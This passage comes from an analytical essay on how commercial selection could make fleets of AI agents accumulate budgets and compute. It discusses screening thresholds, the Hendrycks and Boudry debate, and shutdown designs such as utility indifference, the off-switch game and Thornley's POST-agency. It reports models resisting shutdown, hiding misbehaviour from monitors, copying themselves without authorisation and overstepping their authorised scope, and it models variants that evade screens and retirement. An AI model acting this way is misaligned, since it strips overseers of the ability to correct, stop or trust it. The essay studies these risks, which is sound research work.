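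Under Darwinian adaptation, behaviour is fixed and only the lineages' shares change. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the paper's term for inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage also closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap each generation and passes on the improvement. Under agent-directed adaptation, that lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before. The table gives the number of generations, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories, needed to shrink the loss of growth to a given fraction of its initial size.

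| Kind of adaptation | To 1% of the initial loss | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 5.2 |

With these probabilities, inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection alone only if it closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If it closes 1 per cent, it takes 223 generations to reach the first threshold, which is longer than selection alone takes.

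Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the right behaviour is rare at first. By the paper's formula, adaptation takes about 28 more generations if that behaviour starts out ten times rarer. Initial rarity hardly affects the other two kinds of adaptation, which work even if no agent has the right behaviour at the start. The scarcity of acquisitive variants is therefore less reassuring. If an evaluator rewards revenue and revenue rises with spending, learning could raise spending in every lineage at once.

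The model favours learning in one respect, because it assumes that every attempt moves in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then approach that target as fast as they would the correct one, and trying more variants only gets the agents there sooner. Selection on real outcomes can still correct the population, but slowly if the error is small. If the evaluator aimed for 55 per cent instead of 60, the remaining loss would halve only about every 68 generations in the long run. With the correct target and one variant per generation, it halves in less than one generation.

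### Few base models, chance and short histories

A small number of companies train the base models that many AI agents run on, so there may be little variation for selection to act on. This is a good objection for traits that are in the weights. If every copy of a model is equally inclined to renew subscriptions, selection among the copies cannot spread the habit, and an update from the provider could remove or introduce it everywhere. But the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets shared one model, as did those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, and differences in prompts and code were enough to produce large changes. Budgets and permissions can vary just as freely.

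Chance is a more serious problem for small fleets. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the approximate probability that a single new variant eventually takes over a population. For N members that reproduce by copying, and a variant with advantage s, it is:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

In a fleet of 20 agents, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of taking over, slightly more than the 5 per cent it would have without the advantage. In a fleet of 4,000, its chance is only 2 per cent, but without the advantage it would be 0.025 per cent. Most useful variants disappear even in the larger fleet, but if 40 new ones appeared there each round, at least one of them would more likely than not take over.

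Noisy measurement adds to the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its working agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks. For an agent that can solve half of all such tasks, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which easily hides a real advantage of two or three points.

The third objection, that AI systems have been through very few generations, holds for model weights but much less for everything around them. The 12-unit agents needed about 48 rounds to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. If each round is a new base model and one is released every year, that takes about half a century. With quarterly reviews it takes twelve years, and with weekly changes to prompts and tools it takes less than one. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced its 80 agents in about two weeks, though they formed a branching tree, so the best agent had fewer than 80 ancestors.

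The number of rounds also limits how much selection can do. Picking the best of eight candidates makes any trait at most eight times as likely among those picked as among the candidates. Since 8 is 2 to the power of 3, that is at most 3 bits of information a round, or 60 bits over 20 rounds, and less if the scores are noisy. Sixty bits would be enough to fix a budget at one of 16 levels and settle 56 yes-or-no options, such as whether to renew subscriptions automatically. They are far too few to specify from scratch an elaborate strategy for gathering resources, which would have to come from whatever produces the candidates. When AI systems write their own successors, the limit applies only to the choice among the designs, not to what the designs contain.

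## What the argument assumes about deployment choices

A population's mix shifts towards acquisitive variants only if the people who decide what to deploy favour those variants on balance. Operators may copy them more often because they earn more, and may also look for them and remove some. Let a be the commercial advantage, so that without any check, acquisitive variants leave 1 + a successors for every one that an ordinary agent leaves. If a screen removes a share q of them each round, they lose ground when

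$$(1+a)(1-q) < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

If acquisitive variants have an advantage of 10 per cent, the screen stops them from spreading when it removes more than 9.1 per cent of them each round. At an advantage of 20 per cent, removing 17 per cent is enough. The invented company's quarterly reviews gave large-allowance assistants an advantage of 100 per cent, so its managers would have to remove more than half of them every quarter. No screen is needed where using more resources is a commercial handicap, as it was in the simulated market that charged agents for tokens.

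A screen just above the break-even works very slowly. If acquisitive variants have a 10 per cent advantage and the screen removes 10 per cent of them, they take 457 rounds to fall from half of the population to 1 per cent, even if no new ones arise. Removing 20 per cent cuts that to 36 rounds. A screen that removes 5 per cent only slows their spread, so they go from 1 per cent of the population to half in 104 rounds instead of 48. If the screen also removes 5 per cent of ordinary agents by mistake, the break-even rises to 13.6 per cent of the acquisitive ones.

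The share of acquisitive variants that a screen catches can also fall over time. Imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape the control, as antibiotics do in bacteria, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the *Evolvable AI* paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population is acquisitive, and that acquisitive variants multiply 10 per cent faster than the others each round before screening. Each round, the screen catches 5 per cent of a rare kind, which starts as a hundredth of the acquisitive variants, and 20 per cent of the rest. After 50 rounds the acquisitive share has dropped to 0.09 per cent and the screen appears to be working. The share is back to 0.8 per cent by round 100 and reaches 40 per cent by round 200, nearly all of it the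 rare kind.

Harsher penalties do not necessarily help. In Lo and Zhao's model, people cut the replication of AI systems that they judge to be self-serving. Genuine compliance prevails only if the penalty is strong enough to discourage self-serving behaviour, but not so strong that faking compliance or dodging the check becomes the better strategy. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Such concealment is a bigger problem for habits than for budgets, since anyone with access to the accounts can see a $50,000 allowance.

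### Operators who do not screen

The argument so far assumes that every operator uses the same screen. If half of them instead remove 50 per cent of acquisitive variants each round and the other half remove none, the average removal rate is 25 per cent. That is well above the break-even rate of 9.1 per cent, but whether the variants decline depends on how the two groups are connected.

If all operators draw their new agents from a shared source, such as a public marketplace of templates, each acquisitive variant has a 50 per cent chance of being screened. The number of these variants relative to ordinary agents is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.75 = 0.825 each round, so they eventually disappear. If each group copies only its own agents, the factor is 0.55 among operators who screen and 1.1 among those who do not. The table starts with 1 per cent acquisitive variants in both groups.

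| Connection between the two groups | Acquisitive share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Common stock of agents | practically none |
| Separate, and each group stays the same size | 27% |
| Separate, and each group grows with its agents' successors | 37% |

In the last case, the operators who do not screen also come to run 69 per cent of all agents, up from half.

Real markets lie somewhere in between. Given the two growth factors, acquisitive variants die out only if a fixed share of more than about 10 per cent of each group's new agents moves to the other group every round. Below that, the unscreened group produces them faster than the screened group can absorb and remove them. An industry's average removal rate is therefore of little use without knowing how much the operators copy from each other.

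### Competition against caution

Hendrycks expects competition to shrink the group of careful operators. In a story he labels speculative, companies check AI outputs closely at first, then drop the checks after months or years without needing a correction. A firm whose AI has made good advertisements from detailed instructions finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. To let the AI carry out such open-ended requests, the firm may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that delegate this way outcompete those that refuse.

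The story also involves constraints on behaviour. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will generally do better, even if it rarely uses the extra freedom. Hendrycks concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because others would build less altruistic ones and outcompete them. In terms of the break-even, he expects the commercial advantage to be positive in most markets and the share of operators who screen to fall.

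In 2024, the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes described a related danger that can arise even if firms are not reckless. In their model, profit-maximising firms use AI in production, including the production of more AI. Machines programmed to shift production towards making machines can then displace machines programmed to produce efficiently. Ely and Szentes ask how far competition can prevent this, and they stress that the answer depends heavily on transparency. A firm that cannot see how a machine is programmed must judge it by its results, and may keep buying a machine that is good at generating demand for more machines.

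### Dogs, airlines and cattle

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that Hendrycks infers too much from Lewontin's three conditions. They agree that AI development meets the conditions, but so does dog breeding. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which produced obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

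Domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Boudry and Friederich claim that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so selection alone does not produce selfishness. They also accept part of Hendrycks's argument, that if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off.

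Those who dispute the claim that competition erodes safety point to aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and lapses are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competing operators would cut corners, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. In both industries, customers, regulators and courts put dangerous designs at a commercial disadvantage.

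Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list its failure modes in advance, the way they can for a reactor, and that engineers do not understand the inner workings of deep learning systems well. They compare this limited understanding to crop breeding before genetics, when breeders worked by trial and error and some potato varieties turned out poisonous. In their view, neither problem is a reason to expect selection for selfishness.

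Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument may be right about selfishness, but AI systems could accumulate resources without being selfish. They note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Cattle became so numerous because people find them useful and so breed, feed and house them, not because cattle sought dominance. A fleet of docile purchasing agents could grow in the same way, as long as the people selecting the agents valued something that came with larger holdings. The domestication argument is therefore much stronger against Hendrycks's prediction of power-seeking systems than against the possibility that AI systems will hold a growing share of compute and money.

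### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely matches that between domestication and going feral, but they are less reassured by it. People bred animals for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which did not make the animals harder to control. But people will breed AI for cognitive ability, which may narrow the cognitive gap that makes control possible.

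Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers another objection from Müller and colleagues, that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and hobbyists, competitors and platforms all affect which versions spread. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a platform might later select for engagement or for evading filters.

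Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate decisions, often without a plan. He thinks diverse preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type, just as dogs developed in many directions. He accepts that some people will breed harmful systems, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but attributes the harm to their intentions. Decades of selection for cognitive ability have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control.

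Diverse deployment choices keep a population from changing in one direction only if the people choosing have different preferences. Dog owners wanted different things from their dogs. Companies also want different things from AI agents, but nearly all want revenue. If a larger budget raises revenue in advertising, purchasing and software alike, thousands of independent choices will push agents' budgets up. Chess programs are also a weak comparison for resources, since people don't give a chess program control of money because it plays well.

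Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), which argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators of complex systems can test only outward behaviour, and such tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that in experiments AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting and, by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, without authorisation. They do not attribute these abilities to evolution, but say that they could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

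Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He cited opposition to nuclear power and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID-19 itself caused far more clots. He also wrote that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and for millennia did so without knowing any genetics. The two sides agree on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Boudry thinks such agents would be hard to eradicate but would probably end up in an arms race with their hunters, as computer viruses have.

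Neither side put a number on how close AI is to escaping its breeders' control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued in another PNAS letter that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want existing risk assessments to examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model. For acquisitive variants, the break-even could serve as one measurable threshold. An operator with full deployment logs could estimate both the advantage and the share its screen removes, but would need other operators' data to know how much of the market the screen covers.

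### Selection without creatures

The engineer Eric Drexler objects to treating AI systems as creatures. Boudry quotes Drexler's argument that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Many AI products are compound systems, in which dozens of models may start up on demand, do a short task and stop, with no lasting entity to coordinate them. On this view, no individual exists that could want to persist. Boudry adds that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

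Boudry's addition holds only if a model's performance in use has no effect on whether people keep it, but the example of companies replacing poor performers suggests that performance often matters. Drexler's point about compound systems is harder to answer. If a system takes computing power for one task and then gives it all back, its successor has no computing power to inherit.

Companies still have a workflow that lists which models to start, an account to pay for them and a spending limit after a task ends. These arrangements vary between departments, and managers can copy the one that earned the most. Selection would then act on the workflows, and resources could collect around the successful ones even if no model in them ran for more than a few minutes. Drexler's argument removes the reason to expect a drive for self-preservation in such a system, but whoever compares the results would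 still choose between cheap and expensive workflows.

### How selection can favour helping people

Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, in a draft dated November 2026, quantifies the advantage helpful lineages gain when people restore them after shared failures. Each AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on replication and leaves m successors. A helpful instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people and leaves m(1 − c) successors.

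With probability p, a cycle instead brings a failure that hits every instance of a lineage at once. Each instance then leaves h_A successors through the lineage's own ability to recover, and h_H more if people restore it. People restore a helpful instance with probability s, their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If a share f of a lineage's instances behave helpfully, its long-run growth rate is

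$$I(f) = p\log\left[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f(2s-1)h_H\right] + (1-p)\log\left[m(1-fc)\right]$$

Helping makes the second part smaller and, if people target better than chance, makes the first part larger. The lineage that grows fastest has the helpful share

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Helpfulness works as insurance. The term p/c rises when failures are common or helping is cheap. The other two terms reduce the share because self-directed instances sometimes get restored by mistake, and because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of insurance.

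Suppose a failure occurs in 2 per cent of cycles and helping costs 10 per cent of earnings. If people always target correctly and lineages cannot restore themselves, the fastest-growing lineage is helpful 20 per cent of the time. If people target correctly only 95 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 14.6 per cent. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it, the figure falls to 3.7 per cent.

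Selection favours some helpfulness only above a threshold of targeting accuracy and below a threshold of self-reliance:

$$s > \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p}, \qquad \frac{h_A}{h_H} < \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s)$$

With the same figures, helpfulness persists only if people target correctly more than 85.5 per cent of the time, even if the lineage cannot restore itself. With perfect targeting, helpfulness still vanishes once the lineage's own restoring ability reaches about 20 per cent of what people provide. These values are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao note that the limit p/c depends on how long a generation is taken to be.

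Each condition can weaken. A lineage may invest part of its earnings in restoring itself, and selection favors this over helping once a unit invested this way yields more protection than a unit spent on helping. In the model, helpfulness then drops abruptly to zero. When human support is spread more thinly across a growing AI population, helpfulness instead declines gradually.

Targeting, or restoring only the systems that helped, can fail because it takes effort and its benefits spread to everyone. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check which systems helped and those who restore systems indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally, the indiscriminate group does better because it saves the effort, and targeting dies out. If the careful group keeps some of the benefits to itself, targeting can survive, but only once enough people already do it. Selection among human populations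 is slow, but businesses could abandon targeting within a few years by copying rivals that save money on evaluation.

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, not only after a failure. In the model, selection favours full helpfulness if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is accuracy, B is the reward and c is the cost of helpfulness, with B and c measured as fractions of normal earnings. With 95 per cent accuracy and a cost of 10 per cent, a reward of just over 11 per cent is enough. The same cost gives self-directed instances a reproductive advantage of 1/0.9, or about 11 per cent, which a 10 per cent screen exactly offsets. A moderate reward or screen in every cycle can therefore do more than strong gratitude after rare disasters. But it has to continue. Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness established through control gradually erodes once the control ends, unless people's other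 responses still favour it.

Even a lasting preference for helpful systems would not limit the resources the AI population holds. Lo and Zhao define an instance as a fixed quantity of computing power, so as their AI population grows, so does the compute it uses. In the favourable outcome, AI can grow without human restoration and enough of its activity helps people, so both populations grow without limit. In the unfavourable one, people decline while the AI population grows relative to them. Which outcome occurs can depend on chance. Of 1,000 simulated sequences of failures from the same starting point, only 52 per cent brought helpfulness past the level needed for lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early failures could help people by slowing the growth of AI until helpfulness had caught up.

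### Two decisions in 2026

AI companies' release decisions offer some evidence about how strongly they screen models under competition. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI was in a close race and could have released this valuable product anyway, so its decision counts against the view that commercial pressure always outweighs safety concerns. But one shelved model is not enough to estimate what share of such variants OpenAI catches. A model that is never released to the public can also leave successors if its developer trains later models from it.

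Anthropic moved in the other direction in February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply to more capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge did not depend on what rivals did. Under the new rule, two evenly matched companies with the same policy would both continue development. This is close to the mechanism Hendrycks describes, though the change in commitment does not show that Anthropic released a model it considered unsafe.

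Both decisions were about how a model might behave. A purchasing agent that stays within its authorised scope would pass a test for overstepping whether it was allowed to spend $5,000 a month or $50,000, because the customer sets the limit after the model is released.

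## Shutdownable and corrigible systems

A customer who regrets giving an agent a $50,000 limit can switch the agent off, as long as it doesn't interfere. Researchers have proposed several ways to make sure it won't.

### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent anyone from pressing it, not cause it to be pressed, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

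A simple scheme rewards the agent for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the reward is 10 for the work and 4 for shutting down, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent by hiding a fault, but this reduces the reward for its work to 9. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if it is open about the fault and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 if it hides the fault, so it hides it. If the programmers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, the agent gains by provoking them into pressing the button.

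Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by correcting the shutdown reward:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathrm{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - \mathrm{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

U_N is the value of normal work, U_S is the value of a proper shutdown, and a₁ is what the agent does before the programmers decide whether to press the button. The correction f makes the agent's expected reward the same either way. In the example, being open is now worth 10 in both cases and hiding the fault is worth 9, so the agent has no reason to hide the fault. In general, it will not give up any work to change the chance of a press.

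This indifference also makes the agent careless about whether its successors can be shut down. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writing software to run heavy machinery will not accept even a tiny loss of work to make the machinery obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) likewise finds that such agents may build subagents that do not accept correction. The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, it will build a device that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects the full 10. Hudson reports that his later method meets all the requirements except the one on successors, which he addresses with an extension.

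### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent that wants what its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let U be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. A human who judges well allows the action only when U is positive, so

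$$\mathrm{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathrm{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the expected value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the better of acting at once and switching off. Suppose a purchase has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 50 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 40. Buying at once is worth 14 on average, while deferring is worth 30 because the human blocks the bad purchases. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

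The result weakens when people make mistakes. In the same example, deferring is better than buying at once only if the human makes the right decision more than 65 per cent of the time. An agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer to someone who might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. Hudson points out that the result also requires an agent that already tries to serve the human's interests, and building one is a difficult open problem.

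### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. In the paper's terms, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Utility indifference requires two values to be exactly equal, so any small change to one of them gives the agent a preference. Thornley's agent still has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either becomes.

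Thornley proves that, under some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, such an agent never accepts a loss to make a longer or shorter life more likely. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip instead of none in a short life, and three instead of two in a long one. The agent therefore allows shutdown, even though its makers gave it the wrong goal.

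Thornley concedes that an agent could still block shutdown by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. He proposes having several separate ways to shut it down. He also expects an agent's successors to obey, because the easiest way for it to make a successor is to copy itself, and the copy will have the same lack of preference.

Agents designed to accept shutdown can still plan ahead. Suppose an agent can either add $1 to its user's bank account now or invest and add $3 later. In Thornley's full version of the design, the agent ignores the probabilities of different lifespans and adds up the results for a short and a long life. Taking the $1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, because the user gets it in either case. Investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, because the user gets the $3 only if the agent has a long life, so the agent invests. An agent can therefore accept shutdown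 at any moment and still be good at building up its owner's money.

The training method lowers an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on simple agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to deep reinforcement learning and language models. In unfamiliar test settings, Cullen and colleagues' reinforcement learning agents pursued goals 11 or 18 per cent more effectively than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. Their language model reached the maximum score for usefulness and came close to the maximum for neutrality about lifespan. They describe these results as early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents.

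*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) broadens the goal from obeying a button to complying with shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing such requests, because an agent might be right to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. But an agent that directs 1/4,000 of a fleet's budget would rarely find that its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

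*Towards Shutdownable Agents* cites several experiments in which frontier models resisted shutdown in toy settings. The rest of this section nonetheless assumes that every system in the population, and every successor, obeys every shutdown request immediately.

### Shutdown as the selection step

Suppose that each quarter the company with 4,000 assistants shuts down the 800 that earned least and replaces them with copies of the other 3,200. The company is then using shutdown to select for higher earnings. If earnings follow a normal distribution, the 3,200 survivors averaged 0.35 standard deviations more than the whole fleet. Breeders call this figure the selection intensity.

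Some of this advantage is luck, such as which customers happened to turn up that quarter. Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from differences successors inherit. If it is 0.5, half of the variation in earnings comes from lasting features such as prompts, tools and budgets. The breeder's equation gives the change in the average from one round to the next:

$$R = h^2 S$$

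S, the gap between the survivors' average and the whole fleet's, is 0.35 standard deviations here, so R is 0.175 a quarter. If new variation keeps appearing, this adds up to 1.4 standard deviations over eight quarters, and the average assistant would then earn as much as one that beat 92 per cent of the original fleet. Without new variation, each round of selection would leave smaller differences for the next, and the gain over eight quarters would be roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

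Retiring the lowest earners raises the average budget if systems with larger budgets tend to earn more. Suppose the correlation between budgets and earnings is 0.4, and budgets average $20,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000. If retirement raises average earnings by 0.35 standard deviations each quarter, it raises the average budget by 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 standard deviations, or $1,400. Copies keep exactly the same budgets, so the whole gain carries over to the next quarter. After eight quarters the average budget is $31,200, provided that variation is renewed.

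Obedience makes this selection more exact, because when every assistant complies, the managers get the fleet they chose, along with whatever traits came with high earnings. If half of the assistants the managers tried to retire stayed in service anyway, the selection intensity would drop from 0.35 to 0.16.

None of the three designs is meant to prevent this. Thornley counts an agent as resisting shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Commercial systems are meant to satisfy users, and the quarterly review rewards them for doing so.

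### Why an operator leaves a system running

Selection by earnings could be harmless if operators also shut down systems when the total resources held by AI became a problem. But the operator bears the whole cost of stopping a system, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose that stopping one agent costs its operator 10 and brings a total benefit of 100, perhaps because computing becomes cheaper, shared equally among 1,000 people including the operator. Each person gets 0.1. Stopping the agent would leave the group 90 better off overall, but the operator would lose 9.9 and so leaves it running.

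Suppose each of the 1,000 people runs one such agent. If they all shut their agents down, each would lose 10 and gain 100. But each person is 9.9 better off keeping their own agent running, whatever the others do. A person would choose to shut theirs down alone only if they received more than a tenth of the total benefit of doing so.

The off-switch game does not include this problem, because it has one human with one set of interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players could stand for humanity and all AI systems together, and leave the effects of adding a second human to future work. If the human is the operator, letting the agent continue is worth 9.9 to that person, so an agent that defers asks for permission and gets it. The inequality still holds, but only for the operator's interests, which leave out nearly all the harm to others.

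Even an operator who cared about everyone would need to know about the harm to act on it. A company can see what its own assistants spend, but not how much computing power the agents of a thousand other firms are buying.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Soares and colleagues raise an unsolved question about what shutdown should mean for an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything the agent had built could require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

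When a purchasing assistant shuts down, its owner usually wants a replacement to take over the account, contracts and data, so these resources pass from one assistant to the next. If an account starts at $1,000 and each assistant serves for one quarter and increases the balance by 5 per cent, the account holds $2,653 after twenty quarters, even though all twenty assistants shut down when asked.

*Corrigibility* requires an AI's successors to obey, but it does not limit the resources they inherit, so resources can still accumulate from one system to the next. Thornley's agent is neutral about when it is shut down, but it may invest for as long as it runs, and its replacement can then start with the resources it has built up.

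### The retirement of GPT-4o

A system can also last longer because people do not want to lose it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The model returned only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Many users had become attached to the model, whose style OpenAI called "overly flattering". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the reason "heartbreaking", because some users said nobody had ever supported them before.

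In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model each day, though if that is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among the subscribers who could still choose it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that the removal went ahead on that date, about six months after the first attempt. Developers could still use the model in their own products through OpenAI's API.

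GPT-4o got those extra months without resisting shutdown. OpenAI could have kept it off throughout, but customers' reactions made that harder. Some of its appeal also carried over to later models. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on users who were trying to preserve the model themselves. Turning off GPT-4o would not necessarily stop their versions.

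The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive. OpenAI planned to withdraw the earliest API version on 23 October. The remaining versions are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' guide for site owners, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In November, users also complained about the planned retirement of GPT-5.6 and said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

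GPT-4o's retirement shows that users' attachment can delay a shutdown, but it isn't evidence of resource accumulation. Most users had moved to newer models, so GPT-4o's share of use was shrinking during the delay, and OpenAI still retired the model despite the protests.

### When the off switch is enough

Shutdown can reverse a change in the mix of assistants as well as cause one. If the company retired the fifth of its assistants with the largest budgets each quarter, the average budget would fall by 0.35 standard deviations a quarter. At that rate, the company would undo two years of growth at 0.14 a quarter in just over three quarters. With the same correlation of 0.4, average earnings would also fall by 0.14 standard deviations a quarter, which gives the company a reason not to retire these assistants.

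Shutdown works as a remedy only if systems comply, because retiring systems, like screening them imperfectly, favours those that escape. If 1 per cent of a fleet of AI assistants could dodge retirement unnoticed, and managers tried to retire a fifth of the fleet each quarter for reasons unrelated to dodging, the dodgers would make up half the fleet after 21 quarters. Almost any limit on the whole population would also depend on its members stopping when told, so corrigibility is worth having even though it does not limit the population by itself.

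One body can stop a population from accumulating resources if it knows what the whole population holds, has the authority to shut down any part of it, and has a motive to do so. The invented company could meet all three conditions for its own fleet. It has the deployment logs and runs every assistant, and because it pays the bills, it might well object to directing $188 million a month without having decided to. It could also empty an assistant's account when it retires the assistant, which would stop the money from being passed on to other assistants.

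Across a market, different parties meet different conditions. Operators know what their own agents hold. A model provider can withdraw a model from every customer at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it may not know what those customers' agents own, and it loses revenue by withdrawing the model. The people who bear most of the harm have the strongest motive to stop the agents, but they usually do not control them. A public authority that represented all 1,000 people in the earlier example would gain 90 for them each time it stopped an agent, but it would first have to find out which agents to stop and get the power to order their operators to stop them.

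## Myopic systems retrained on what succeeded commercially

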